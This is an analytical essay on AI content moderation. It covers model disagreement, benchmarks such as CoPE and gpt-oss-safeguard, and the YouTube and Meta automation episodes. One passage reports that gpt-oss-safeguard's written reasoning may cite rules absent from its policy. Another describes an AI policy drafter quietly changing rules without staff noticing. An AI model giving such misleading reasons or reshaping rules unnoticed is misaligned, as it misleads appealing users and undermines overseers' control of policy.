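Disputes between people were harder for language models than disputes between people and bots. Six models received a community's description and rules, then approved or removed individual comments. The last recorded decision counted as correct. The best model's macro F1 was 0.61 on undisputed human decisions, 0.59 where people had disagreed with a bot, and 0.51 where people had disagreed with each other. Half of the test decisions were removals, so guessing would score about 0.5. The models did not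 see the rest of the conversation, which may have lowered all three scores. Where moderators disagreed, the last decision may be only the view of whoever acted last.

### Seven systems and the same sentences

Automated systems also rate the same text differently. In *Model-Dependent Moderation*, Fasching and Lelkes (2025) compared seven systems on more than 1.3 million English sentences. They built the sentences from templates, combining 125 groups of people with hateful, neutral or positive phrases and sometimes adding a call for harm. The systems were Google's Perspective, moderation services from OpenAI and Mistral, and four general-purpose language models from 2024. Each scored the sentences from 0 to 1.

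| Sentences | Highest average score | Lowest average score |
|---|---|---|
| Hateful, about all groups | Mistral's service, 0.94 | Perspective, 0.51 |
| Hateful, about "woke people" | Mistral's service, 0.94 | OpenAI's service, 0.42 |
| Positive, about "alt-right members" | Mistral's service, 0.96 | GPT-4o, 0.00 |

The systems also treated slurs differently. For sentences such as "All [slur] are great people" that used slurs for Black people, Claude 3.5 Sonnet gave scores between 0.86 and 1.00, while OpenAI's service gave scores between 0.02 and 0.14.

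Different scores do not always lead to different decisions. Mistral's service appeared to flag a sentence above about 0.63 and OpenAI's above about 0.40, so at a score of 0.5 OpenAI's would flag the sentence and Mistral's would leave it up. Perspective gave no yes-or-no answer, and it scores toxicity, which is broader than hate speech. Fasching and Lelkes still found that the other systems' yes-or-no answers varied between groups. A platform that changed suppliers could therefore change what its users may say without changing its policy.

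Opposite answers from two systems show that one is wrong only if both were answering the same yes-or-no question. Fasching and Lelkes deliberately gave the language models no definition of hate speech, to see what the models would treat as hateful without one, so the systems were answering different questions. A policy that protects race and religion but not political opinion would allow many insults to "woke people" that a broader policy would prohibit. A high hate-speech score for praise of white nationalists could be right for a platform that bans support for hate groups. The study shows that the systems are not interchangeable, but without human labels or a common policy, it could not show which of them was mistaken.

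Models also tend to disagree where people do. Nakamura and colleagues had 13 language models and three people classify texts from 14 political science studies using the same instructions. In the seven studies where people agreed most, two models picked at random gave different answers about 8 per cent of the time when the people were unanimous and about 27 per cent when they were split. Ambiguous texts or instructions would explain this pattern, but so would texts that are hard for everyone despite having a right answer. The pattern is therefore weaker evidence that no right answer exists.

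Some mistakes are clearly the models' fault. *What Types of Hate Speech Samples Do LLMs Struggle With?* tested definitions of hate speech from platform policies, laws and academic theory, and found errors that persisted under all of them, particularly on posts that depend on context. Disagreement between models is most useful for deciding which posts a person should review. *Knowing When to Escalate* (2026) tests this use on hate speech by comparing disagreement among AI agents with disagreement among human labellers.

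### Whether software can be accurate where people disagree

If accuracy means agreement with individual opinions, there is a limit to how accurate any system can be on posts that divide people. When 60 per cent of people want a post removed and 40 per cent want it left up, either decision goes against at least 40 per cent of them.

A platform can define a correct decision as one that applies its rules faithfully. A labeller may think a rule foolish and still see that a post breaks it. According to *CoPE* (2025), which presents a small model for labelling content, platforms generally write the policies for frontline reviewers as "black and white codes" that leave little to personal judgement. Trained people can apply the same rules to a sample of posts and compare the software's decisions with their own. Accuracy is therefore possible for every post on which the rules give a clear answer,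 even if users dislike that answer.

Even with detailed guidelines, people disagree about how to label some posts. In the experiment by Röttger and colleagues, labellers who had such guidelines still disagreed about 6 per cent of the tweets on average. Majumdar and colleagues gave Gemma 4 and Qwen3.5 the whole of Bluesky's policy, and the two models usually reached the same decision. When they did not, they tended to cite different parts of the policy. Two of the researchers then judged which model had decided better, and they agreed only slightly more often than chance, with a kappa of 0.27. On posts that one model called rude and the other acceptable, the two researchers gave the same verdict only 40 per cent of the time.

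A platform could get more agreement by writing cruder rules, such as a ban on certain words, but it would then remove many harmless posts, as Twitch's filter did. Nakamura and colleagues argue that mechanical rules in general are easy to apply consistently but usually fit the intended concept less well. *It is not enough to give your moderation rules to ChatGPT* (2026) argues that moderation also needs deliberation, appeals and interpretation of a community's values. This is a strong objection to leaving moderation to software with a rulebook, but a weaker one to measuring how well the software applies the rules, as long as nobody takes the result as a measure of whether users accept the decisions.

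To publish a single figure, someone has to choose an answer for every post that the rules leave open, but a platform can report a range instead. Nakamura and colleagues propose this for averages, counting every ambiguous text first as a "no" and then as a "yes". Suppose a sample of 1,000 posts has 20 clear violations and 10 posts that the rules would allow a reviewer to judge either way. The prevalence of violations is then between 2 and 3 per cent. If the software flags the 20 clear violations and none of those 10 posts, its recall is 100 per cent when the 10 count as harmless and 67 per cent when they count as violations.

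## Applying a rule and deciding what the rule should be

Content moderation involves three jobs: finding the relevant facts, applying a written rule to them, and deciding what the rule should be. Someone has to do the third when a platform's rules don't settle how to handle a post. Giving every post in a benchmark one correct answer means treating that decision as already made, so a high score is no evidence that the rule is a good one.

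### The photographs taken for a doctor

The New York Times' *A dad took photos of his naked toddler for the doctor* (2022) gives a fuller account of the father who lost his Google account over medical photographs of his child. In February 2021, a nurse asked the family to send pictures before a video appointment. The father's phone backed the photographs up to Google, which closed his account two days after he took them. Google was also his phone provider, so he lost his phone number and could not get the security codes for his other accounts. Police investigated and concluded that no crime had occurred. He sent Google the police report, but the company refused to restore his account.

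The mistake involved human review as well as software. Google's classifier flagged the photographs, and a human reviewer would then have checked whether they met the federal definition of child sexual abuse material. Google's head of child safety said its reviewers had not seen a rash or redness. The reporter, who saw the photographs, found the decision to flag them understandable. EFF blames both the software and the human review.

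Nobody could tell from the photographs alone why Mark had taken them. Google flagged another father's medical photographs in Houston at almost the same time, and a detective quickly cleared the father after seeing his messages to the paediatrician. The rule was easy to apply once investigators knew the purpose of the photographs. Carissa Byrne Hessick, a law professor who writes about these crimes, agreed with the police that medical images did not qualify as abuse.

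Mark's appeal raised questions about the rule itself. Google told the newspaper that it had also found a video of a young child in bed with an unclothed woman. Mark could no longer open the video, but thought it was probably a private family moment. A more accurate image classifier would not help anyone decide whether a company should restore an account after the police find no crime, or how much the company must tell the user about the evidence.

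Detecting copies of known abuse images is a good example of a closed task, except that facts can still be missing. A Facebook study cited by EFF found that 75 per cent of 150 accounts reported to the authorities had sent the images without malice, for instance out of outrage or as a bad joke. In the second half of 2021, LinkedIn reported 75 accounts to European authorities because their files matched known abuse images, but manual review confirmed abuse material in only 31 cases.

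### The argument of *AI Snake Oil*

In *AI Snake Oil* (2024), Narayanan and Kapoor devote a chapter to why AI can't fix social media. Kapoor had helped to build moderation software at Facebook, according to Science News' *A new book tackles AI hype*. They describe moderation as "automating judgment", and their earlier *A sneak peek into the book* gives the main argument:

1. Once people have labelled thousands of posts on either side of a line, AI can learn where the line is.
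2. Deciding where to draw the line depends on values.
3. New posts keep testing where the line should be.
4. AI can therefore implement policy but not make it.

Their main example is a photograph from the Vietnam War of a naked girl fleeing a napalm attack. When Facebook removed it around 2016, many people, including Narayanan, assumed a crude classifier had flagged it simply for nudity. He later learned from a book by the media scholar Tarleton Gillespie that Facebook's policy staff had already discussed this photograph, decided not to allow it, and put it in the training materials for moderators. The public was objecting to the rule itself, which Facebook had applied correctly.

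The two are less sweeping about the rest of moderation. They told Hendrix, in an interview also called *AI Snake Oil* (2024), that AI is already very good at detecting what is in an image and could take over much of frontline moderators' work. They would keep some people to hear appeals, no matter how accurate the software is, and to notice new kinds of difficult posts.

The chapter's recap lists seven shortcomings of AI for moderation, which appear to match the seven sections before it:

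| Shortcoming | Example |
|---|---|
| It misses context | Photographs for a doctor look like abuse |
| It misunderstands other cultures | A model misreads a local insult |
| It learns from the past | A classifier has seen no examples of a new kind of abuse |
| People outwit it | Users discussing eating disorders invent slang to avoid a ban |
| Lives can depend on it | A user may be about to harm themselves |
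| Regulation complicates it | Copyright law makes YouTube more responsive to copyright holders than to ordinary users |
| It cannot draw the line | People disagree about whether to show a famous war photograph |

Regulation can increase wrongful removals even if the software stays the same. A company that is penalized for each violation it leaves up, but not for each harmless post it removes, has a reason to lower its threshold for removal.

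The first four shortcomings look most serious for classifiers that learn only from old labels. *AI Snake Oil: Exercises and discussion prompts*, a guide for teachers, asks which of the limits described in the chapter general-purpose models could reduce, and notes that platforms made little use of such models in 2024. In a Goodreads review, the economist Jason Furman criticised *AI Snake Oil* as a whole for failing to compare AI with "flawed humans". That comparison matters here because human reviewers also failed to recognise Mark's photographs as medical.

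### Whether moderation at this scale is desirable

Gillespie raises a separate objection in *Content moderation, AI, and the question of scale* (2020). He notes that companies often justify automation by the enormous size of their platforms, but writes that even if they could automate moderation effectively, "it is not clear that we should".

A platform's size makes automated moderation necessary only if that size is taken as given. A company that cannot moderate billions of posts without software could instead grow more slowly or let smaller communities govern themselves. An essay in Logic magazine's issue on scale argues that very large platforms differ in kind from what they once were, and that they ask society to tolerate even universally condemned material being briefly available. More accurate moderation would reduce that material, but one company would still set the rules for a large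 part of public conversation.

Dave Willner, who helped write Facebook's first content policies and later ran trust and safety at OpenAI, thinks automation could make social media less centralised. He argues that moderation is so cumbersome that it has helped concentrate social media in a few companies, and that cheap software would let small or federated platforms manage without a large staff. This is plausible, but large platforms would save money too, so cheaper moderation might not change the balance between large and small platforms. The argument also doesn't settle whether people want software to judge their conversations.

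### The case for models that apply written rules

Willner made his wider argument in a March 2024 talk at Harvard, which Iyer published as *Transcript* (2024). He divides moderation into values and classification, and thinks public debate concentrates on values because everyone has opinions about them. He believes platforms fail mainly because they are bad at classifying posts, whatever their values.

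He blames this partly on the limits of human moderators. Few people can apply a hundred-page policy while making a thousand decisions a day, so policies have to be short. Moderators tend to learn an approximate version of the rules and stop consulting the text. The work is tiring, often dull and sometimes traumatic, and people on Airbnb's outsourced teams stayed about nine months on average. Conventional classifiers then learn to copy the moderators' decisions, including their mistakes.

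Moderators cannot rely on shared common sense in place of detailed rules. When Facebook first outsourced nudity moderation to India, its rules listed specific things to remove, plus anything else "sexually explicit". Moderators began removing photographs of people kissing and holding hands. People can therefore also make the kind of cultural misunderstanding that Narayanan and Kapoor list as a shortcoming of AI.

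Willner recalls that 12 Facebook employees, after a year of reporting abuse images, agreed only about 40 per cent of the time on which ones to report. This probably means that all 12 agreed on 40 per cent of the images, since even two people choosing at random between two answers would agree half the time. Any two of them may have agreed much more often. If each person independently departed from the usual answer on 7 per cent of images, all 12 would agree on about 42 per cent of them, but any two would agree on 87 per cent.

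A large language model can receive the whole policy with every post, does not get bored, and can record a reason for each decision. In 2022, within a week or two of getting access to GPT-4, Willner and a few engineers got it to match more than 90 per cent of his decisions. The result was promising, but the standard was one person's judgement. The talk also gives neither precision nor recall, so the figure means little if violations were rare.

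Willner puts the most emphasis on how language models help the people who write the rules. Retraining a large team takes so long that policy writers mostly have to guess how moderators will react to new wording. With a language model, they can try two versions on the same posts and compare the results immediately.

Willner reads the war photograph differently from Narayanan and Kapoor. He thinks it is easy to agree that Facebook should allow Pulitzer-winning photographs, but hard to get every moderator to recognise them all. If Gillespie's account is right, that difficulty does not explain why Facebook removed the photograph, because moderators had been trained on that image. But it could help explain why Facebook had no general exception for famous photographs. A platform may reject a good rule because its moderators could not apply it, so better software can give platforms more rules to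 choose from.

### How a model applies a written policy

Willats, Pennington and colleagues (2025), in *Classification is a RAG problem*, describe the change as one from asking "is this hate speech?" to asking "does this violate the hate speech policy?" The process usually has five steps:

1. Staff write a policy that defines its terms and lists what counts as a violation and what does not.
2. For each post, the platform gives the model the policy and the post together.
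3. The model returns a verdict, in some cases with written reasoning.
4. The platform decides what to do with the verdict, such as removing the post or sending it to a person.
5. Staff compare a sample of verdicts with their own, revise the policy, and run the same posts again.

The earlier joke about drowning the mayor in a dry fountain shows why wording matters. Three invented rules treat the post differently:

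| Rule | Does the dry fountain matter? | Decision |
|---|---|---|
| Remove statements that the author intends to hurt someone | No | Leave up |
| Remove calls for violence, except obvious jokes | Yes | Leave up if the model knows about the fountain |
| Remove all calls for violence, including jokes | No | Remove |

A model could apply the first and last rules without knowing anything about the town. To apply the middle one, it would need a fact that the post may not contain. Testing can show what each rule would remove, but it can't determine which rule the platform should adopt.

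In *Using LLMs for Policy-Driven Content Classification*, Willner and Samidh Chakrabarti, the former head of Meta's civic integrity work, give advice on writing policies for general-purpose models (Willner and Chakrabarti, 2024). They recommend defining every important term. Without a list of protected groups, for example, a model may overlook gender or treat hobbyists as a protected group. They also recommend putting exceptions before violations, and common or especially important categories first, because models tend to choose the first category that fits. They conceded at the time that the method was brittle, slow and expensive, and that the resulting policies could be hard for people to read.

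Developers have since released models built for this job. *CoPE*, by Chakrabarti, Willner and colleagues, presents one that is small enough to run on a single consumer graphics card and answers in under a fifth of a second. The model's training data pairs the same posts with contradictory policies. A post might violate a broad hate speech policy but be acceptable under one that covers only violent threats. No single definition of hate speech fits both policies, so the model has to use the text of the policy it is given.

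This training needs policies that give clear answers, and the researchers used language models to find unclear wording. They wrote a policy and had one model rephrase it without changing its meaning. A labelling tool based on GPT-4 then applied both versions to the same posts. People read only the posts that received different labels, revised the policy, and repeated the process until the labels nearly matched. This saves a lot of labelling, but it can miss mistakes that the tool makes under both versions.

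### What the tests found

CoPE's developers compared it with OpenAI's GPT-4o, using posts and policies that they had kept out of training. The scores are F1:

| Test | CoPE | GPT-4o |
|---|---|---|
| Hate speech, developers' own test | 0.91 | 0.87 |
| Hate speech, public Ethos dataset | 0.84 | 0.84 |
| Toxic speech | 0.90 | 0.75 |
| Sexual content | 0.89 | 0.82 |
| Self-harm | 0.88 | 0.88 |
| Harassment | 0.73 | 0.30 |

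These are good results for a model about 1 per cent of the size of the largest ones. But CoPE's lead over GPT-4o disappears on Ethos, which other researchers labelled, and two classifiers with fixed categories came close there, scoring 0.83 and 0.82. CoPE's advantage elsewhere may come partly from training on labels made the same way as the test labels. The developers also selected policies that people could apply consistently, and tested only in English. The results are therefore evidence about applying clear rules, and they support Willner's case much better than a claim about moderation as a whole.

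OpenAI's *Technical Report* (2025) tests gpt-oss-safeguard, a pair of openly released models that write out their reasoning before giving a verdict. In the hardest test, each model received several policies at once, and its answer counted as correct only if it was right about every policy. The table also includes Safety Reasoner, the internal OpenAI tool that the released models are based on.

| Model | Right on every policy | F1, OpenAI's 2022 test | F1, ToxicChat |
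|---|---|---|---|
| gpt-oss-120b, before special training | 32.5% | 0.80 | 0.77 |
| gpt-oss-safeguard-120b | 46.3% | 0.83 | 0.79 |
| GPT-5 Thinking | 43.2% | 0.80 | 0.81 |
| Safety Reasoner | 52.2% | 0.83 | 0.81 |

The model could score 46.3 per cent and still apply most rules correctly. OpenAI does not give the number of policies, but if there were five and the model's errors were independent, a model that was right about each policy 86 per cent of the time would be right about all five only 47 per cent of the time. Special training raised this score by 14 points and the two F1 scores by less than three, so it may help most when a model has to distinguish between several policies.

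Applying a rule accurately can also take a lot of computing power. OpenAI says that in some recent launches, safety reasoning used up to 16 per cent of the total. The company often starts with strict rules and relaxes them as it learns more about the risks.

The evidence on consistency is mixed. A model doesn't get tired, but Palla and colleagues found that trivial changes to a prompt can alter its decisions. *CoPE* also cites research in which equally accurate classifiers gave conflicting verdicts because of small differences in training, such as the random numbers used to start the process. Willner argues that one model's biases are at least easier to study than those of a workforce that keeps changing. This is an advantage, but relying on one model makes appeals less effective. If independent reviewers each wrongly remove a certain kind of post 10 per cent of the time, two in a row will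 do so 1 per cent of the time. A model that misreads a post the same way every time will reject every appeal, so appeals need a different model, new information or a person.

Written reasons are also less useful to users than they seem. OpenAI warns that gpt-oss-safeguard's reasoning may include rules that are not in the policy it was given. Someone appealing a removal needs to know which rule the platform applied, and a plausible but mistaken reason could lead them to argue the wrong point. The explanations are easier to defend as a tool for editing policies. Willner thinks it hardly matters whether they are the model's true reasoning, because staff can use them to find and correct unclear wording.

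### Whether AI can help to make the rules

The claim that AI cannot make policy could mean that it cannot draft good rules or that it has no authority to adopt them. The evidence increasingly suggests that it can draft good rules. In 2023, OpenAI had experts ask GPT-4 to explain its labels so that they could find ambiguities in a policy, and the company hoped that models would eventually identify new risks that needed their own rules. In the experiment described earlier, automatically drafted policies worked about as well as expert-written sections in several subjects.

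Willner (2026), in *AI is Removing Bottlenecks to Effective Content Moderation at Scale*, describes a more practical case. He wanted to block requests for AI systems to undress or sexualise real people in photographs. He described the problem and supplied examples, and software from Zentropi, the company he founded with Chakrabarti, produced a working labeller in about an hour. The labeller covered euphemisms and other patterns he had not specified, so the software helped to write the rule as well as apply it. Willner had not tried the labeller on a second dataset and expected it to do somewhat worse there. He also has a commercial interest in the result.

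Most people would probably support that rule, so the case is weak evidence about rules that people disagree about. When people disagree, AI can still list the possible rules, find posts that each option would affect, and set out the arguments for each. Narayanan and Kapoor go too far when they conclude in their preview that AI "does not and cannot have a role" in the hard part of moderation.

Writing excellent rules does not give a model the right to impose them on a platform's users. In Britain, specialist lawyers draft government bills, but only Parliament can pass them, and better drafting would not give the lawyers a right to legislate. A community might delegate some decisions to a model, but the model's authority would then come from the community's consent, which its members could withdraw.

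Human approval does not guarantee legitimacy either. Facebook's staff had considered the war photograph carefully, and many people still thought the company had no right to suppress it. Users may care whether they had a say, whether the company gave its reasons, and whether anyone will listen if they object.

An AI that drafts a moderation policy can end up deciding what the rules are without anyone noticing. If staff approve a draft of 26,300 words, the length of Meta's policy, they may overlook a group missing from the list of protected characteristics. Even the order of the categories can change which posts are removed. To look for such changes, staff could apply the old and new versions to the same random posts and read those on which the verdicts differ. If the versions disagreed on 60 of 10,000 posts, people could read all 60 before deciding which rule they wanted.

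Several of the seven shortcomings the book identifies are largely technical. Better models, fuller context and newer examples could reduce mistakes about context, culture, new kinds of abuse and evasion. ModerationBench found that detailed rules raise F1, which suggests that clearer policies help too. But some facts will remain unavailable. Willner points out that calling someone an elephant could mean that they are old, wise or Republican, depending on a relationship outsiders know nothing about.

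Self-harm and regulation involve both kinds of limit. How reliably software recognises someone in danger is a technical question, but deciding how certain it should be before a platform contacts the police means weighing the harm of missing someone against the harm of an unwanted visit. Deciding which speech is acceptable is mainly a question of legitimacy. Willner expects better classification to cause more fighting about values, because the rules will have more effect, and his opponents largely agree.

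Mark's case also involves both applying a rule and deciding what the rule should be. A model with access to his family's messages to the doctor might have identified why he took the photographs. But EFF argues that companies should protect private conversations with encryption that keeps even the provider from reading them. Giving the model those messages would have required Google to search more of the family's private life, and people can reject that however accurate the model is.

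## What happened when large platforms automated moderation

Two large platforms have moved content review from people to software quickly enough for outsiders to compare the results before and after. YouTube did so in spring 2020, when its reviewers went home because of the pandemic, and Meta followed in 2026, after language models made fewer mistakes than its human reviewers in tests.

### YouTube in spring 2020

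With few reviewers available, YouTube could either let software remove videos that people would normally have checked, or leave many of those videos up. Tubefilter (2020) quotes the company describing this as a choice between under-enforcement and over-enforcement, and YouTube chose over-enforcement. From April to June, the first full quarter of the new arrangement, it removed more videos than in any earlier quarter (YouTube, *Responsible policy enforcement during Covid-19*, 2020).

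| | January to March 2020 | April to June 2020 |
|---|---|---|
| Videos removed | 6.1 million | 11.4 million |
| Appeals | 166,000 | 325,000 |
| Videos reinstated | 41,000 | 160,000 |
| Appeals per 1,000 removals | 27 | 29 |
| Reinstatements per 100 appeals | 25 | 49 |

The later removal figure comes from Neowin's *YouTube removed the most number of videos in a single quarter* (2020). The appeal and reinstatement figures come from a copy of The Verge's report on thevergetoday.pages.dev. The Hungarian government's *YouTube set a record in the second quarter of 2020* gives only 116,000 appeals for the earlier quarter, but The Independent's *YouTube removes record number of videos as human moderators replaced by AI* reports that appeals nearly doubled, which fits 166,000.

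Users appealed about as often per removal as before, but YouTube reversed itself twice as often. At the old rate, 11.4 million removals would have led to about 77,000 reinstatements instead of 160,000. This is good evidence that a larger share of the removals were wrong. YouTube acknowledged that it had "accepted a lower level of accuracy" in areas such as child safety and violent extremism, where removals more than tripled.

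It is harder to say how much worse the decisions became. YouTube had added staff to handle appeals, and some of the reinstatements followed appeals from an earlier quarter. People may also have uploaded different kinds of videos during lockdowns. Removals rose 87 per cent over the previous quarter but only 27 per cent over the same quarter of 2019, when YouTube removed 9.0 million videos.

The episode is also a poor test of whether software judges videos worse than people do, because YouTube deliberately let its software act on less certain cases. The figures include no estimate of how many violations viewers would have seen under a stricter threshold, so they can't show whether YouTube made the right choice. They do show that YouTube had relied on human reviewers to settle uncertain cases, and that without them it had to treat those cases as clear.

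### Meta cuts back its automated removals

Meta cut back on automated moderation in early 2025. EMARKETER's *Meta’s content moderation pullback cuts takedown errors, removals* reports that Joel Kaplan, Meta's chief global affairs officer, said scanning for every kind of violation had led to "too many mistakes". Meta would keep scanning for illegal and severe violations but rely more on users' reports for less serious ones.

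Meta's *Integrity Reports, First Quarter 2025* (2025) estimates that one or two in ten of the millions of removals the company made each day in December 2024 may have been mistakes. The estimate excludes action against large spam attacks. Meta then switched off some of its least accurate systems, gave other classifiers more information, raised thresholds, and in some cases required several reviews before a removal. By the end of March 2025, it had halved its enforcement mistakes in the United States. In August, Meta's *Integrity Reports, Second Quarter 2025* (2025) put the reduction at more than 75 per cent.

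Social Media Today objected that a company that removes far less content will make fewer mistakes, and cited a 20 per cent drop in Meta's proactive detection of bullying and harassment. The objection is strong, because the number of wrongful removals is the number of removals multiplied by the share that are wrong. If that share fell from 15 to 10 per cent, that alone would cut mistakes by a third. To cut them by 75 per cent, Meta would also have had to reduce its removals by about 62 per cent.

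Later figures suggest that the number of wrongful removals fell much more than their share of all removals. In *Integrity Reports, Third Quarter 2025* (2025), Meta estimated its worldwide precision at more than 90 per cent on Facebook and more than 87 per cent on Instagram, so about one removal in ten was still a mistake. The comparison is loose because the 75 per cent reduction applied only to the United States. Nightingale, in *Meta touts reduction in policy enforcement 'mistakes'*, gives Meta's counts of false positives for the quarter as 36.5 million on Facebook and 16.2 million on Instagram, or about 570,000 a day in total.

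Meta also said that these mistakes made up less than 0.1 per cent of everything people posted. That figure is a useful measure of how often Meta wrongly removes posts, but it doesn't show how well Meta judges difficult ones, because most posts are clearly within the rules.

According to Meta's *Precision* (2025), Meta estimates precision from samples of posts it has acted on. For violations it missed, it reports prevalence, the share of views that go to violating posts. The table covers violent and graphic content on Facebook.

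| Quarter | Prevalence (share of views) | Meta's main explanation for the change |
|---|---|---|
| October to December 2024 | 0.06–0.07% | |
| January to March 2025 | about 0.09% | More sharing of such posts, and efforts to reduce mistakes |
| July to September 2025 | 0.19–0.20% | New training and procedures for the reviewers who label the sample |
| October to December 2025 | 0.15–0.16% | Adjusted detection software |
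| April to June 2026 | 0.20–0.21% | Events in the world |

Prevalence roughly tripled in 18 months. Each explanation is plausible, but together they make it very hard to tell how much more violence people saw. If better-trained reviewers recognise more violations in the sample, measured prevalence rises even if the posts on Facebook stay the same. The estimate may have changed again in 2026, because Meta's *Integrity Reports, H1 2026* (2026) announced that AI would help measure prevalence in later reports. If similar models enforce the rules and measure the results, the statistics will also omit any kind of violation that both miss.

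Software can also fail suddenly. Human reviewers make many mistakes, but they seldom all start making the same one at once. Late in 2025, a bug more than doubled Meta's false positives for what the company called a very brief period. An earlier bug had reduced its enforcement against organised hate on Facebook.

### Language models take over reviews

Meta was testing language models throughout 2025. Early in the year, it used them to take posts out of the human review queue when a model was highly confident that they broke no rule. By December, it was planning to move to newer models over the next few years.

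The move began in March 2026, when Meta promised in *Transforming content enforcement with AI* (2026) to give the new systems the leading role only where they had consistently beaten the existing ones in every test. People would still write the rules, check the models' performance and make the final decision when a user appealed the loss of an account. On the same day, Bloomberg Law's *Meta to Reduce Role of Outside Content Moderators in Favor of AI* (2026) reported that Meta would soon rely less on the outside firms that supply many of its reviewers.

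Meta published several early results. One system stopped 5,000 attempts a day to trick people out of their login details. No review team had caught any of these. Another system reduced user reports of accounts impersonating well-known people by 80 per cent. A system for detecting adult sexual solicitation found more than twice as many violations as people did, and its error rate was over 60 per cent lower.

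The solicitation result is the most informative because it covers both missed violations and mistakes. Suppose human reviewers removed 100 posts and were wrong about 10 of them. If the system found twice as many violations and its share of wrongful removals was 60 per cent lower, it would make 180 correct removals and about 7.5 wrong ones, so it would make fewer mistakes in total while removing many more posts. This assumes that "rate of mistakes" means the share of removals that are wrong, but Meta does not define the term. Meta also chose which results to publish.

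Some evidence from the live platforms is also favourable. Nudity and sexual activity on Facebook fell from 0.10–0.11 per cent of views in late 2025 to 0.07–0.08 per cent in the second quarter of 2026, a fall that Meta's *Community Standards Enforcement Report* (2026) attributes to the use of language models. Meta's own estimate of its average precision at the end of June was about 91 per cent on Facebook and 92 per cent on Instagram, no worse than the previous autumn.

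In the same month, the Financial Times reported that language models had taken over about half of Meta's human review requests. Summaries of its article disagree about when this happened. The Decoder's *Meta employees warn AI moderation rollout is too fast* dates the change to 2025, while the Chinese news site 凤凰网's *Meta被曝使用AI取代人工审核员 大模型已接管50%请求* (2026) dates it to 2026. The later date is much more likely, because in December 2025 Meta still described the newer models as in testing. heise online's *Meta increasingly relies on AI moderation instead of human reviewers* (2026) reported that AI was to handle nine out of ten moderation tasks for some kinds of content by the end of 2026.

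Half of the review requests is far less than half of all moderation decisions, because older software already made many decisions without a person. If software decided 90 of every 100 cases and people decided 10, automating half of the human cases would raise the software's share only from 90 to 95 per cent. But the older software had left those five cases to people, so they would probably be harder than average.

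### What Meta's employees reported

On 25 November 2026, The Guardian published accounts from Meta employees who thought the change was going badly. *Meta's Content Moderation Said to Be Severely Broken* (Harrison Dupré, 2026) summarises their complaints. They said the AI systems often missed nuance, particularly outside English, and removed posts that should have stayed up. They also said users found it harder to reach someone who could correct a mistake. One employee who tried to contact certain teams found that Meta had disbanded them.

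Summaries differ on how deep the staff cuts were. Harrison Dupré writes that some teams were left with two-thirds or half of their former staff, while *Meta insiders warn AI moderation push risks sweeping political consequences* (2026), from the news site bdnews24, reports some groups losing half or two-thirds of their staff.

The bdnews24 article also gives figures from Repro Uncensored, a group that tracks online censorship. It recorded 210 account takedowns on Meta's platforms in 2025 and 657 in the first six months of 2026, about six times as many per month. The increase is consistent with the employees' account, but the 2026 count includes more than two months before Meta announced the new systems, and the group can record only the cases it learns about. Its total is also tiny compared with the tens of millions of wrongful removals Meta estimates it makes in a quarter.

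The employees could see failures that an average hides, but they could not measure how common they were. Some had also lost colleagues because of the change and may have feared for their own jobs. Meta denied that its enforcement was politically biased and said that in its latest tests the new systems made 13 per cent fewer mistakes than humans and found 10 per cent more violations.

### What the 13 per cent leaves open

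Meta's percentages and its employees' complaints can both be true. The 13 per cent is a relative reduction, so its importance depends on how often human reviewers were wrong, which Meta did not disclose. It is also a reduction per decision, so the total number of mistakes depends on how many decisions the software makes. The table starts from a million human decisions and uses three invented error rates.

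| Human error rate | Human mistakes | AI mistakes, same number of decisions | AI mistakes, twice as many decisions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 2% | 20,000 | 17,400 | 34,800 |
| 10% | 100,000 | 87,000 | 174,000 |
| 20% | 200,000 | 174,000 | 348,000 |

If the AI makes 13 per cent fewer mistakes per decision but twice as many decisions, it makes 74 per cent more mistakes in total (0.87 × 2 = 1.74). Total mistakes rise once the number of decisions grows by more than about 15 per cent. This is hypothetical, because Meta has not published how many decisions the new systems make. Replacing human decisions one for one would reduce mistakes. But software makes each extra decision cheap, which gives a platform a reason to check posts it would never have sent to a person. The extra decisions might be worthwhile if they also removed many more violations.

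The 10 per cent is also relative to the number of violations human reviewers caught, so the reduction in missed violations depends on how well the humans did. If they caught half of the violations in the test, the AI caught 55 per cent and missed a tenth fewer than they did. If they caught 80 per cent, the AI caught 88 per cent and missed two-fifths fewer. The humans cannot have caught more than about 91 per cent, or the AI would have found more violations than there were.

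An average can also improve while results get worse for some users. Suppose that 90 per cent of decisions concern widely spoken languages and 10 per cent concern smaller ones, and that humans have the same error rate in both. If AI makes 20 per cent fewer mistakes in the large languages and 50 per cent more in the small ones, total mistakes fall to (0.9 × 0.8) + (0.1 × 1.5) = 0.87 of the human level, exactly the 13 per cent improvement that Meta reported. The same could happen with satire, political speech or any other small group of difficult posts. Employees who work on those posts would then see more mistakes even though the company's average had improved.

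Meta's reply also leaves out how it chose the test posts. They might have been chosen at random, reported by users or flagged by older software, and the size of the improvement could differ for each. Before deploying a system, Meta compares the system's decisions with those of its most experienced reviewers. This is a sensible standard, but it means that a "mistake" is partly a disagreement with those reviewers.

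It is unclear which model achieved the result. In June, heise online reported the same figures, 13 and 10 per cent. It also reported that Meta had been using Google's Gemini for moderation and had told employees to switch to its own model, Meta's Muse Spark. In November, Meta gave the same figures and attributed them to its latest tests. The new results may have matched the earlier ones by chance, or Meta may have been repeating the earlier ones. If the figures came from Gemini, they would be weak evidence about Muse Spark.

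### Comparing software with human reviewers

AI's mistakes alone don't show that people would do better. Human reviewers also misjudged the medical photographs that led Google to close Mark's account, and Willner recalls the 12 Facebook employees often disagreeing about abuse images. The mistakes Meta estimated for December 2024 came from people and older software working together.

Error rates measured in ordinary operation can make human moderators look less accurate than they are, because platforms tend to give them the hard cases. In an invented example, software decides 900 easy posts and gets 2 per cent wrong, while people decide 100 hard ones and get 15 per cent wrong. The people's error rate is more than seven times the software's. But if the software would get 30 per cent of the hard posts wrong, using it for every post would raise the total number of mistakes from 33 to 48.

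In *AI is replacing online moderators, but it's bad at the job*, a 2025 Bloomberg report published in The Star, 12 of the 13 moderators interviewed said their AI tools made the work harder. One, in Kazakhstan, estimated that the tool's suggestions were wrong about 80 per cent of the time. Another, a TikTok moderator who reviews African videos and is given the pseudonym Kevin, put the figure at up to 70 per cent. In one video, the tool flagged a car's low fuel gauge instead of its speedometer, which read 200 kilometres per hour.

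Moderators may see few of the posts that software handles well, so these estimates probably exaggerate its overall error rate. They also concern older tools than the ones Meta began using in 2026. The moderators' accounts are better evidence that a poor tool can add to human work. Kevin spent time correcting the software's labels, and Michael Nkoko, a former Meta contractor, said that appeals against senseless removals created more work while his daily quota stayed the same.

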